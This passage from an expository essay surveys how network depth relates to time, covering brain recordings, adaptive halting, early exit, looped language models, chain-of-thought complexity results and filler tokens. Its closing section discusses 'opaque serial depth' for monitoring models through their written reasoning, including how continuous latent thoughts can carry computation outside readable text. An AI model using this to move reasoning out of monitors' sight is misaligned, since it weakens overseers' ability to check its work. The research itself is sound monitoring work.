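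The advantage had limits. The version trained on ImageNet did not clearly beat two of the feedforward networks, although a version trained on another set of photographs beat them all. The average of the other people's reaction times predicted a person's reaction times better than any network did. The researchers measured success by correlation, which would be the same whether each step stood for 10 milliseconds or 50, so their network predicts which pictures take people longer but not by how many milliseconds.

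### Layers and lags in language areas

Language models allow a more direct comparison between depth and time. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used recordings from nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the same words to GPT2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, and stored the state of every layer for each word.

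They then fitted linear models to predict the brain activity from these states, with a separate model for each layer at every *lag*, meaning the time before or after the start of a word, from two seconds before to two seconds after. This gave 48 curves for each brain region, one per layer, each peaking at the lag where that layer predicted the activity best. The main analysis covered 1,709 words, each of which GPT2-XL had ranked as the most likely next word.

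In three of the four regions, deeper layers tended to peak later. The table gives two correlations between layer number and peak lag. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their order.

| Region | Electrodes | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | No clear pattern | −0.24 |
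| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The spread was largest in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. The researchers found the same general pattern with Llama 2. (In *Author Correction* (2026), they replaced a figure with faulty plots and confirmed that the results had not changed.)

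The pattern might only reflect the succession of words. Early layers might represent the previous word and late layers the current one, in which case a gradual mixture of the two would produce the same drift. This is plausible because the podcast averages about 0.36 seconds per word, which is less than the half-second shift. Goldstein and colleagues tested this explanation by creating 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers, with each layer a weighted average of the first and last. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations. This is evidence against a simple mixture, but the real layers could move from one word to the next in a less regular way and still produce the drift.

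The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Goldstein and colleagues report a probability below one in a trillion that the correlation in the inferior frontal gyrus arose by chance, but they calculated it by treating the 48 layers as separate observations. Most middle layers change the residual stream only slightly, so neighbouring layers have similar states and will tend to peak at similar lags. This leaves far fewer than 48 independent points. A further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients still found the effect, but it did not correct for the similarity between layers.

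Goldstein and colleagues also compared the language model with a traditional hierarchy of sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning. The peaks for these four levels were not in a statistically significant order. But with only four levels, even a perfect order would arise by chance one time in 24, so this test could hardly have supported the traditional hierarchy.

### Whether the match makes depth a kind of time

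The network's side of this comparison contains only layer numbers, from 1 to 48. All the milliseconds come from the brain.

Correlations are also a poor measure of durations. If four layers peak at 0, 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, Spearman's and Pearson's correlations are both 1, as they are if the peaks come at 0, 10, 20 and 30. If the peaks come at 0, 10, 20 and 300, Spearman's correlation is still 1 and Pearson's is 0.81, close to the value for the inferior frontal gyrus, even though one interval is 28 times as long as the others.

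The match supports the idea that the brain passes through states resembling those of the layers, in roughly the same order. This could happen without any deeper similarity, because the task imposes some order. Both a listener and a language model have to identify a word before combining its meaning with the rest of the sentence. According to the 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain*, researchers still debate whether the brain and language models compute in the same way or only arrive at similar results.

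The brain also seems to carry out this sequence differently. Goldstein and colleagues found it within single regions, where activity matched early layers first and later layers afterwards. They suggest that a recurrent network may be a better model of a language area than a stack of separate layers. On that view, the layers resemble an unrolled version of the brain's process, and each layer corresponds to one step.

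Any duration assigned to each step between layers would depend on how many layers the model has, even if the listener's brain took equally long. In the temporal pole, spreading 500 milliseconds over the 47 transitions between GPT2-XL's layers gives about 11 milliseconds per step. If Llama 2, with 32 layers, covered the same 500 milliseconds, the figure would be about 16.

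## Networks that decide how many steps to run

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs every token through all of them, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. Other networks have a *halting rule*, which stops the computation once the network's state meets some condition. The recurrent network that Spoerer and colleagues compared with human reaction times had such a rule. In these networks, the input affects when processing ends, so the end may be more than a choice by whoever describes the network.

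### Adaptive computation time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a halting rule that a network learns during training. At each step, an extra unit computes a *halting value* between 0 and 1 from the current state. The network keeps updating its state on the same input until the halting values add up to at least 0.99.

Suppose the values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running total goes from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, so the network stops at step 4. The first three values become the weights of the first three steps. Step 4 gets the *remainder*, which is whatever the earlier weights leave of 1, here 0.2. The output is a weighted average over all four steps:

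$$y = 0.1\,y_1 + 0.3\,y_2 + 0.4\,y_3 + 0.2\,y_4$$

If the four steps give "yes" a probability of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the network's answer is their weighted average, 0.73, rather than the last step's 0.9. In this example, step 3 counts twice as much as step 4. The network averages its states in the same way before it moves on to the next input. Graves expected training to shift nearly all the weight onto a single step, which would make the averaging unimportant.

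According to Graves, a network tends to "ponder" each input for as long as it can unless training penalizes extra steps. He therefore added to the training loss the sum of the number of steps and the remainder, multiplied by a *time penalty*. In the example, the sum is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. It includes the remainder because training works by small adjustments, which usually leave the number of steps unchanged but can still change the remainder. Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the remainder to 0.15 and the sum to 4.15.

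The cost still jumps when the number of steps changes. With values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.38, the total after three steps is 0.98, so the network runs a fourth step and the cost is 4.02. If the third value rises to 0.39, the network stops at step 3 and the cost drops to 3.4. Graves's training method ignores these jumps.

In the parity test, the network sees up to 64 digits at once, each 1 or −1, and has to determine whether the number of ones is odd. Without extra steps it was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With low time penalties the average error was below 5 percent, and the more successful networks took more steps when there were more digits. In addition problems, the most efficient networks took about one more step for each extra digit, as in adding by hand. Sorting was less successful, since the error fell from about 12 to 6 percent but the best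 networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

Extra steps hardly improved the network's prediction of the next character in Wikipedia text, but it still took more steps at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops. The number of steps was not just a measure of uncertainty, because the network took no more than usual over ID numbers, which are hard to predict however much computation is used.

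More steps do not always help. *Learning to Reason With Adaptive Computation* (2016) gives an example that its network classified wrongly but would have classified correctly if it had stopped after one step.

### Leaving before the last layer

A network whose layers all have different weights can also stop early if it can produce an answer partway through. *BranchyNet* (2017) adds side classifiers to an image network and returns the first answer whose entropy is below a threshold. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM, 2022) applies the idea to each token in T5, a Google language model. A token exits when a confidence measure passes a threshold, which CALM derives from error tolerances the user sets.

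An image classifier can ignore the layers it skips, but a language model may need them for later tokens. Suppose that in a 12-layer model, the token "the" exits after layer 4 and the next token goes through all 12 layers. At each layer, attention at the new token uses keys and values from "the". Layer 5 can still compute them because it needs only the output of layer 4, but layer 6 needs the output of layer 5 at "the", which doesn't exist. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding ($D^3$)* (2025) states more generally that if an earlier token exited at layer j, its keys and values are missing wherever they depend on the output of a layer after j.

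There are several ways round this:

- CALM copies the exit state upwards, so layers 6 to 12 treat the output of layer 4 as their own input at "the". This did no harm in small T5 models, according to *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), but the depth-decay paper warns that errors can spread to later tokens.
- A model can forbid later tokens to go deeper than earlier ones, so they never need a missing layer. *River-LLM* (2026) finds this faster in practice than copying, at the price of less freedom over where to exit.
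- The software can run the skipped layers later, alongside the next token. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) points out that this saves waiting time but no computation.

LayerSkip (2024) belongs with the last group. It drafts several tokens with the early layers and checks them with the rest. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a way to compute the actual keys and values in parallel, and describes this as effective but complicated to engineer.

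When an early-exit model runs the skipped layers later, it chooses the next token before it finishes the computation at the current position. Layers 5 to 12 at "the" then have to run only before the later computations that use their outputs, and not before the model chooses the next word. The prediction at that position is therefore complete before the stored state is.

### Solving for a settled state

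*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) starts from a network that applies the same layer repeatedly and receives the original input again each time. Such networks often approach a *fixed point*, a state that the layer leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x)$$

Here x is the input and z* is the settled state, which the network uses to produce its answer. For example, if f(z) = 0.5z + 1 for some input and the state starts at 0, it goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2.

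A deep equilibrium model doesn't have to go through these states. It can solve z = 0.5z + 1 as an equation. *Deep Equilibrium Based Neural Operators for Steady-State PDEs* (2023) lists the usual methods, including Newton's, which gets from 0 to 2 in one step in this example. The model therefore specifies the fixed point where the computation ends, but not the sequence of stages that leads to it. An intermediate state of 1.5 would tell us about the solver, and a different solver might never produce it.

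*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) explains that the number of repetitions needed to reach a fixed point depends on the architecture and on how difficult the input is. Repeatedly applying 0.5z + 1 gets within 0.01 of its fixed point in 8 steps, while 0.9z + 0.2, which has the same fixed point, needs 51. For some functions, repetition never reaches the fixed point. With f(z) = 2 − z, the state alternates between 0 and 2 forever, although there is a fixed point at 1 that Newton's method finds in one step.

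*Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) compared equilibrium models, which solve for a fixed point, with networks that simply repeat their layers. On CIFAR-10, repeating the layers could be both faster and more accurate than solving for the fixed point.

### Looped language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models that repeat a block of layers for each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 loops, these eight layers give a depth of 132.

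The researchers randomly varied the number of loops during training, around an average of 32, so that the model would later work with different numbers of loops. An earlier attempt had failed because the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32.

In the successful version, accuracy on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) was 57.2 percent with 4 loops, 66.1 with 8, 68.4 with 16 and 69.9 with 32. The model solved almost none of the GSM8K word problems with one loop and at least 34.8 percent with 32. The results for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are harder to interpret because the paper describes performance as near its peak after 8 loops, but its table lists 45.1 percent for 8 loops and 65.2 for 32.

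The useful number of loops also depended on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On harder science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

Geiping and colleagues then let the model stop when two successive loops gave nearly identical predictions, although they had not trained it to halt. It took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics, and its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. The keys and values missing after an early stop were less of a problem than in ordinary transformers, because every loop computes them with the same weights. A later token can therefore use the deepest ones available from each earlier token.

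That conversation benchmark may be too easy a test of early exit. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance collapses when Huginn exits after only a few loops, because generating the current token itself depends on the late loops. With all 32 loops, Huginn solved 39.3 percent of GSM8K problems at 21.7 tokens per second. Two methods limited to 8 loops were much faster but solved only 27.1 and 32.7 percent.

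*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. In the researchers' own tests, the models match ordinary models two to three times their size on most benchmarks. Training began with 8 loops, but the researchers reduced the number to 4 because the loss became unstable.

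Ouro has a learned exit gate. After each loop the gate gives a probability of stopping, on the assumption that the model has not stopped already. If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three loops, the chance of having stopped by each loop is

$$0.2, \quad 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6, \quad 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.84,$$

and it is 1 at the fourth loop. The model doesn't draw a random number. It stops at the first loop where this total reaches a threshold q, and it uses that loop's prediction alone, without averaging. With q = 0.5 it stops at loop 2, and with q = 0.9 at loop 4. Whoever deploys the model chooses q and can change it without retraining.

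On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gate reached about 66 percent accuracy with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67.4 percent when all four loops ran. It skipped more than a third of the loops and lost little more than one percentage point. A much simpler rule, which stops when the state changes little from one loop to the next, came within one or two percentage points of the gate's accuracy.

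Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping only the last loop's keys and values while generating text. This shrank the cache to a quarter of its size and hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K (78.85 percent instead of 78.92). When they kept only the first loop's keys and values, accuracy fell to 18.73 percent. The smaller cache matters because *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) identifies the cache, along with the time each loop adds, as the greater obstacle to running many loops on small devices.

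Mixture-of-Recursions, by Bae and colleagues, uses small routers to give each token its own number of loops. In one version, a router sets this number when the token enters the block, before any looping starts. In the other, a router scores the tokens at every loop, and only those with the highest scores continue. With three loops, all tokens take the first, two thirds take the second and one third take the third, an average of two per token. Whether a token continues depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. During training, the other tokens include ones that come later in the text. These don't exist yet during generation, so the researchers needed an additional method to predict which tokens would be selected.

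### More loops than in training

Zhu and colleagues also ran Ouro for up to 8 loops. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU for the 1.4-billion-parameter base model, and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, for two versions with extra training in reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU, base 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
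| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 (as trained) | 67.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Accuracy rises steeply at first and peaks at or near the fourth loop. On MMLU it then declines slowly, but the larger reasoning model loses almost half its score by loop 8. Small errors have more chances to matter in a long answer, which may be why reasoning accuracy falls more. The decline also shows that the model's state hasn't settled by the fourth loop, because a settled state would give the same answer at loop 8.

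Huginn tolerates more loops, probably because the number of loops varied during its training. After the researchers averaged its weights from several points in training, they got their best GSM8K result with 64 loops, twice the average number used in training.

Looping also seems to need the right training from the start. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that two studies from 2026 found no gain from adding loops to conventionally pretrained language models. Looped models are harder to train, too. *Solve the Loop* (2026) lists instability, memory use that grows with the number of loops, and more computation than comparable feedforward models need.

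Even if a model tolerates extra loops, its state may keep changing. Geiping and colleagues followed Huginn's states over many loops and found that the states for many tokens approached a fixed point. Others went into orbit, and a few drifted steadily in one direction, which might let the model count its loops.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied oscillation in two small models that solve puzzles. Near a solution, one component of the state oscillated and died away more slowly than the rest, which kept the rest from settling. When the researchers removed this component near a solution, the model settled sooner and gave the same answer. Suppressing the oscillation earlier made one of the models worse at its task, so this kind of motion can be part of the computation early on but only delay settling near a solution.

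### Comparing the endings

According to Machamer and colleagues, a privileged endpoint can be a product of interest, an equilibrium or a final stage. One way to compare a network's possible endings with this list is to ask what would change if the network ran another step.

| Ending | What determines it | Effect of another step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed last layer | The architecture, for every input alike | None is available without adding a layer |
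| Crossed threshold | The state, together with the threshold | It may change the answer |
| Settled state | The repeated function and the input | It changes nothing |

A fixed last layer fits the idea of a final stage, but the state after it is special mainly because the output matrix uses it. A settled state is the best candidate for an end point in its own right because it is an equilibrium, so running more steps would not change the answer.

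In practice, software has to test whether a state has settled, and that test is another threshold. The software might stop when a step is smaller than 0.01. With f(z) = 0.9z + 0.2, each step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance, so the state could still be almost 0.1 away from its fixed point. A state that moved by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on would pass the same test after about a hundred steps, even though it would grow without limit if it continued.

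Whether a state has settled can also depend on how one describes it. As a clock hand turns, its direction changes but its length doesn't. Park and Rusch built a model on this principle, in which certain rotations of the state don't change what it represents. The state may therefore keep rotating after everything that matters for the answer has stopped changing. Equilibrium in this model is relative to a description, but the description isn't arbitrary, because the architecture guarantees that these rotations are irrelevant.

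A crossed threshold needn't be an equilibrium, but in Graves's network it makes the ending part of the causal structure as well as the description. A component brings about the end, and an intervention can change when it happens. If someone raised the first halting value in the example from 0.1 to 0.3, the total would reach 1 at step 3 and the fourth step would not happen. By contrast, when researchers say that the sodium channel's mechanism ends once sodium has entered, nothing in the neuron stops as a result.

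Halting rules also bring depth a little closer to having durations. If one token takes 8 loops and another takes 32, the looping should take about four times as long for the second, whether the chip is fast or slow. The network and the text determine this ratio, though the actual times still depend on the hardware. The ratio can disappear when a server holds every token in a batch until the slowest one finishes.

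### The designer's price for time

Graves had to choose the time penalty by hand, and the networks' behaviour was "quite sensitive" to its value. In his logic task, networks with low penalties took several steps per input and made almost no errors, while those with high penalties took only one step. The designer may therefore determine when the computation ends more than the mechanism does.

But the penalty acts only during training. It helps explain why the network has these halting weights, just as the rest of the loss helps explain the other weights. Once training is over, the weights are part of the set-up, whatever produced them. Evolution presumably also penalized the time and energy that neurons use, so such a penalty is not unique to artificial systems.

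Ouro's q remains in force during the run, and changing it changes when the model stops while every trained weight stays the same. One can count q as part of the set-up too, like the temperature around a sodium channel, but then the mechanism that ends at loop 2 is the model together with its setting. Graves's networks also had an upper limit, usually 100 steps. A network that reached this limit would stop there whatever its state, just as a network with a fixed last layer stops at that layer. His trained networks stayed far below the limit.

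The penalty weakens the inference from the number of steps to the difficulty of the input. Some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate, because the penalty for each step was small. The penalized quantity can also differ from the number of steps the network runs. In a variant of the method, Graves treated each halting value as a probability of stopping and penalized the expected number of steps. A network could then have a halting value of 0.98 at step 1, zero at the next eight steps and 1 at step 10. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network runs all ten. Graves found that networks learned to do this and made their final outputs large enough to dominate the weighted average despite their tiny weight.

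## Chain of thought as added serial computation

A looped model can take extra steps before it writes the next word. An ordinary transformer can't, but it can write intermediate tokens before its final answer. This *chain of thought* may be a few lines of working for a sum or many pages from a model trained to reason. Writing it runs the network more times, which allows a much longer sequence of computations, each building on earlier results, than a single forward pass does.

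### The longest chain

The *serial depth* of a computation is the length of the longest chain in which each part depends on the result of the one before. Suppose again that cell (l, t) is what layer l computes at position t. It depends on the streams that enter layer l at this position and earlier ones, and those streams contain only the output of lower layers. Each cell in a chain of dependent cells is therefore in a higher layer than the one before, so a chain in a network of L layers can have at most L cells, however long the text is. The key-value cache doesn't change this limit, because the vectors it stores for a layer also come from lower layers.

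Generated tokens lift this limit. After the last layer, the software picks a token and feeds it in below the first layer at the next position, where the chain can start climbing again. Generating n tokens therefore allows a chain of

$$n \times L$$

cells. With 4 layers and 10 generated tokens, the longest chain has 40 cells. If someone supplies the same 10 tokens in advance, it has 4. The network computes 40 cells in both cases, but only generation can link them all into one chain.

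The length of the chain sets a minimum running time on a given machine, as in Newell's real-time constraint. If each layer takes 0.2 milliseconds, the supplied text takes at least 0.8 milliseconds and the generated text at least 8 milliseconds, even with unlimited processors.

A token carries much less information than the residual stream. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. Later positions can still read the vectors stored at earlier ones, but a result from layer 20 can reach layer 3 at a later position only by affecting which token the software picks.

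### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists study the limits of shallow computation with *circuits*, graphs of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its inputs to its output. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the length. The gates can be AND, OR and NOT, or threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. One threshold gate can check in a single step whether a million votes contain a majority, so these circuits can do a lot in parallel.

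Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if they answer immediately. The proof assumes that the MLPs can be computed with little memory and that the number of bits in each value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to point to any position. The circuits in the proof are *uniform*, meaning that one program with little memory can write out the circuit for any length. Without uniformity, circuits could solve some problems that no program can, because the answers for each length could be built into the wiring of that length's circuit.

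The assumption about precision can change the result. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far more bits than anyone could use in practice. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that earlier proofs assume exact addition of a long list of numbers with one rounding at the end, while real software rounds after each addition. With a constant number of bits and rounding at every addition, they get AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates. Such a transformer cannot determine whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd number of ones.

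These theorems concern exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. They suspect that the limit results from parallelism, and that any architecture that can process a whole text at once as efficiently as a transformer will probably have similar limits.

Networks with different numbers of layers can compute the same function, as the collapsing linear network showed. But if circuit size is limited, which rules out giant lookup tables, a problem can require a minimum depth regardless of the method used to solve it.

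### Tracking a shuffled row

Suppose that five objects stand in a row and a list of instructions rearranges them:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth | E D A C B |
| Reverse the first three | A D E C B |

A model with a chain of thought can write out the right-hand column. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible rearrangements, so each step is a lookup in a table of 14,400 entries. A fixed number of layers can do that lookup however many instructions came before, but the model has to write one row for each instruction.

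A faster method combines the instructions before applying them. The first two combine into one instruction that fills the new row from old positions 5, 2, 1, 3 and 4. The last two combine into one that fills it from positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, which turns E B A C D into A D E C B, as in the table. A network can combine all the pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one instruction is left. For 1,024 instructions this takes 10 rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more.

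*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can track states and determine whether a path connects two points in a graph if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In training experiments, the depth that networks needed for state tracking closely matched the theory.

A fixed number of layers is probably not enough. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in *NC1*, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer within the TC0 bound can track the row through lists of every length.

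Li and colleagues call this task inherently serial, which is a little misleading. The required depth grows with the input, but 10 rounds of pairing can replace 1,024 written rows. A long chain of thought is therefore not evidence that a problem requires one.

They also trained small transformers on the task. Even networks with few layers did well with a chain of thought, but without one, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing one object out of five. Because a chain of thought also gives the network more examples to learn from, they trained other networks with the intermediate results as targets at each position, without feeding those results back in. Networks in this *hint* condition got the extra information without the longer chain of computation, and they did not solve the task, so the longer chain seems to be what helped. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow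 networks with hints did well on lists of moderate length.

### How much the written steps add

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved that transformers of constant size can solve the two tasks they studied by writing derivations in common mathematical notation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal related the number of written steps to standard classes of problems. The last row of the table is from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

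| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems that a program can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the shuffled row |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |
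| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written steps. To prove what transformers can do, they idealize the architecture. Each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, no position attends to itself, and a layer can normalize a chosen part of the residual stream. The limits they prove hold without these idealizations. Their positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

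The construction by Li and colleagues shows clearly how writing can replace depth. The network writes one token for each gate of a circuit. The vector that marks each position also contains the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs, so the network only has to look up two bits and combine them. To compute "x₂ and not x₁" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it writes 1 for "not x₁" and then 1 for the whole expression. Since each result is fed back as input, a network of fixed depth can evaluate a circuit of any depth. T written steps are enough for any circuit with T gates, even if the network's numbers have a constant number of bits. But the theorem is non-uniform, because it allows a different network for every input length.

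Short chains of thought add much less. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. So even when every token depends on the one before, a different computation may get the same answer with far less serial depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a logarithmic number of steps does not take their transformers beyond the bounds for immediate answers. The argument fails for long chains, since 1,000 binary tokens can form about $10^{301}$ chains.

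More steps always help eventually. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for every reasonable r(n) of at least n and every positive ε. CoT(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that transformers can decide in a number of steps proportional to r(n). With n^1.01 steps, for example, they can solve some problems that they cannot solve with n.

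Le and colleagues start their proof from known simulations between transformers and Turing machines. These simulations are inefficient and on their own would only separate r(n) from its ninth power. Le and colleagues narrow the gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input length. The theorem shows that a suitable problem exists, but it does not give a natural example that people would want solved.

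### More tokens without a longer chain

A longer text gives a network more computation and, if the network generates the text, a longer chain. *Filler tokens* add computation without lengthening the chain. If someone adds ten dots after a question, the network runs all its layers at ten more positions, each of which can use the question. But the dots don't depend on anything the network computes, so the longest chain still has L cells.

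Early results with filler text were mostly discouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote only dots, as many as the working would have needed, did no better than one that answered directly. We would expect this if the model needed a longer chain of serial steps, but it might also have been unable to use the dots.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) includes a test of models trained on a mixture of filler and written steps that depended on the problem. With filler, they performed at the baseline on problems of length 12 and 14. One model solved over 95 percent of the shorter problems, but it still solved 93 percent with only a tenth of the filler, so it was hardly using the filler.

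More recent models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without letting them write out their reasoning. On problems that involve adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, either kind of filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent. Filler before the question did not help, as we would expect from the causal mask.

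*Reading Between the Dots* also found gains in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. The paper cites similar reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These gains can't come from greater serial depth. The extra positions probably let the models do more in parallel, such as looking up several facts at once or repeating an unreliable step.

Filler can also help when the model generates it. The computation graph then contains a path of n × L cells, because the software picks each dot from the output of the last layer. But if the model would write a dot whatever it had computed, changing the computation at one position cannot affect the next position through the dot. Each link through a dot would fail the intervention test for a real arrow, so the long path would contribute nothing to the answer.

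*Think before you speak* (2023) describes training a model on text with special pause tokens inserted at random places. The model doesn't have to predict the pauses, but it can learn to use the computation at those positions. Like filler dots, pauses supplied in the input add cells without lengthening the chain of serial steps.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) keep the long chain but replace its tokens with vectors. Their method, Coconut, uses the vector from the end of a forward pass directly as the input at the next position. This *continuous thought* can carry far more than 17 bits. They report that one vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together, while a written step commits it to one. Coconut did better than ordinary chain of thought on some logic problems that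 require a lot of search.

The table compares these options for a network with 4 layers and 10 positions. It also includes a network whose layers pass a state from each token to the next, as recurrent networks do. A chain in that network can move sideways as well as up, so it can have up to 4 + 10 − 1 = 13 cells. Each of the four networks computes 40 cells.

| What happens at the 10 positions | Longest chain | Longest chain with no written token in between |
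|---|---|---|
| A transformer reads supplied text, dots or pauses | 4 | 4 |
| A recurrent network reads supplied text | 13 | 13 |
| A transformer generates tokens | 40 | 4 |
| A transformer generates continuous thoughts | 40 | 40 |

### Measuring the depth of current models

The last column of the table matters for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls this quantity *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation without an interpretable intermediate step. If it is small, a model solving a problem that requires a long chain of dependent steps must pass some intermediate results through the text.

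Because what counts as a layer is partly a convention, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead, each with at most two inputs. A neuron that multiplies four inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a ReLU has a depth of 4. The multiplications happen in parallel and count as one step, adding four numbers in pairs takes two, and the ReLU takes one. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they calculate a depth of at most

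$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where T is the number of tokens. This is 11,662 at the longest text the model supports, and doubling the text adds only 20.

These figures are upper bounds, because depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is generally intractable. An upper bound limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence, which can reassure a monitor, but it does not show that the model performs thousands of useful ones. Many late layers in Llama 3.1 70B, for example, barely use one another's results.

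The bound on opaque serial depth depends even more on which steps count as interpretable than on the way of counting. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 on its opaque serial depth if the intermediate drafts do not count as interpretable, and 23,571 if they do. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's bound is either 28.6 times as large or almost the same.

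Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for this judgement. A written step counts as a break in the chain if the model learned to produce tokens there by imitating human text, if the tokens still come from that vocabulary, and if nobody has changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. The rule does not require anyone to understand the text. Its advantage is that developers can apply it before they train a model. For a standard transformer with hidden dimension d and text length S, the depth is roughly

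$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 32 layers, a dimension of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the text adds 32, while doubling the layers doubles the total. (The numbers are not comparable with those for Gemma, because the two papers allow different elementary operations.)

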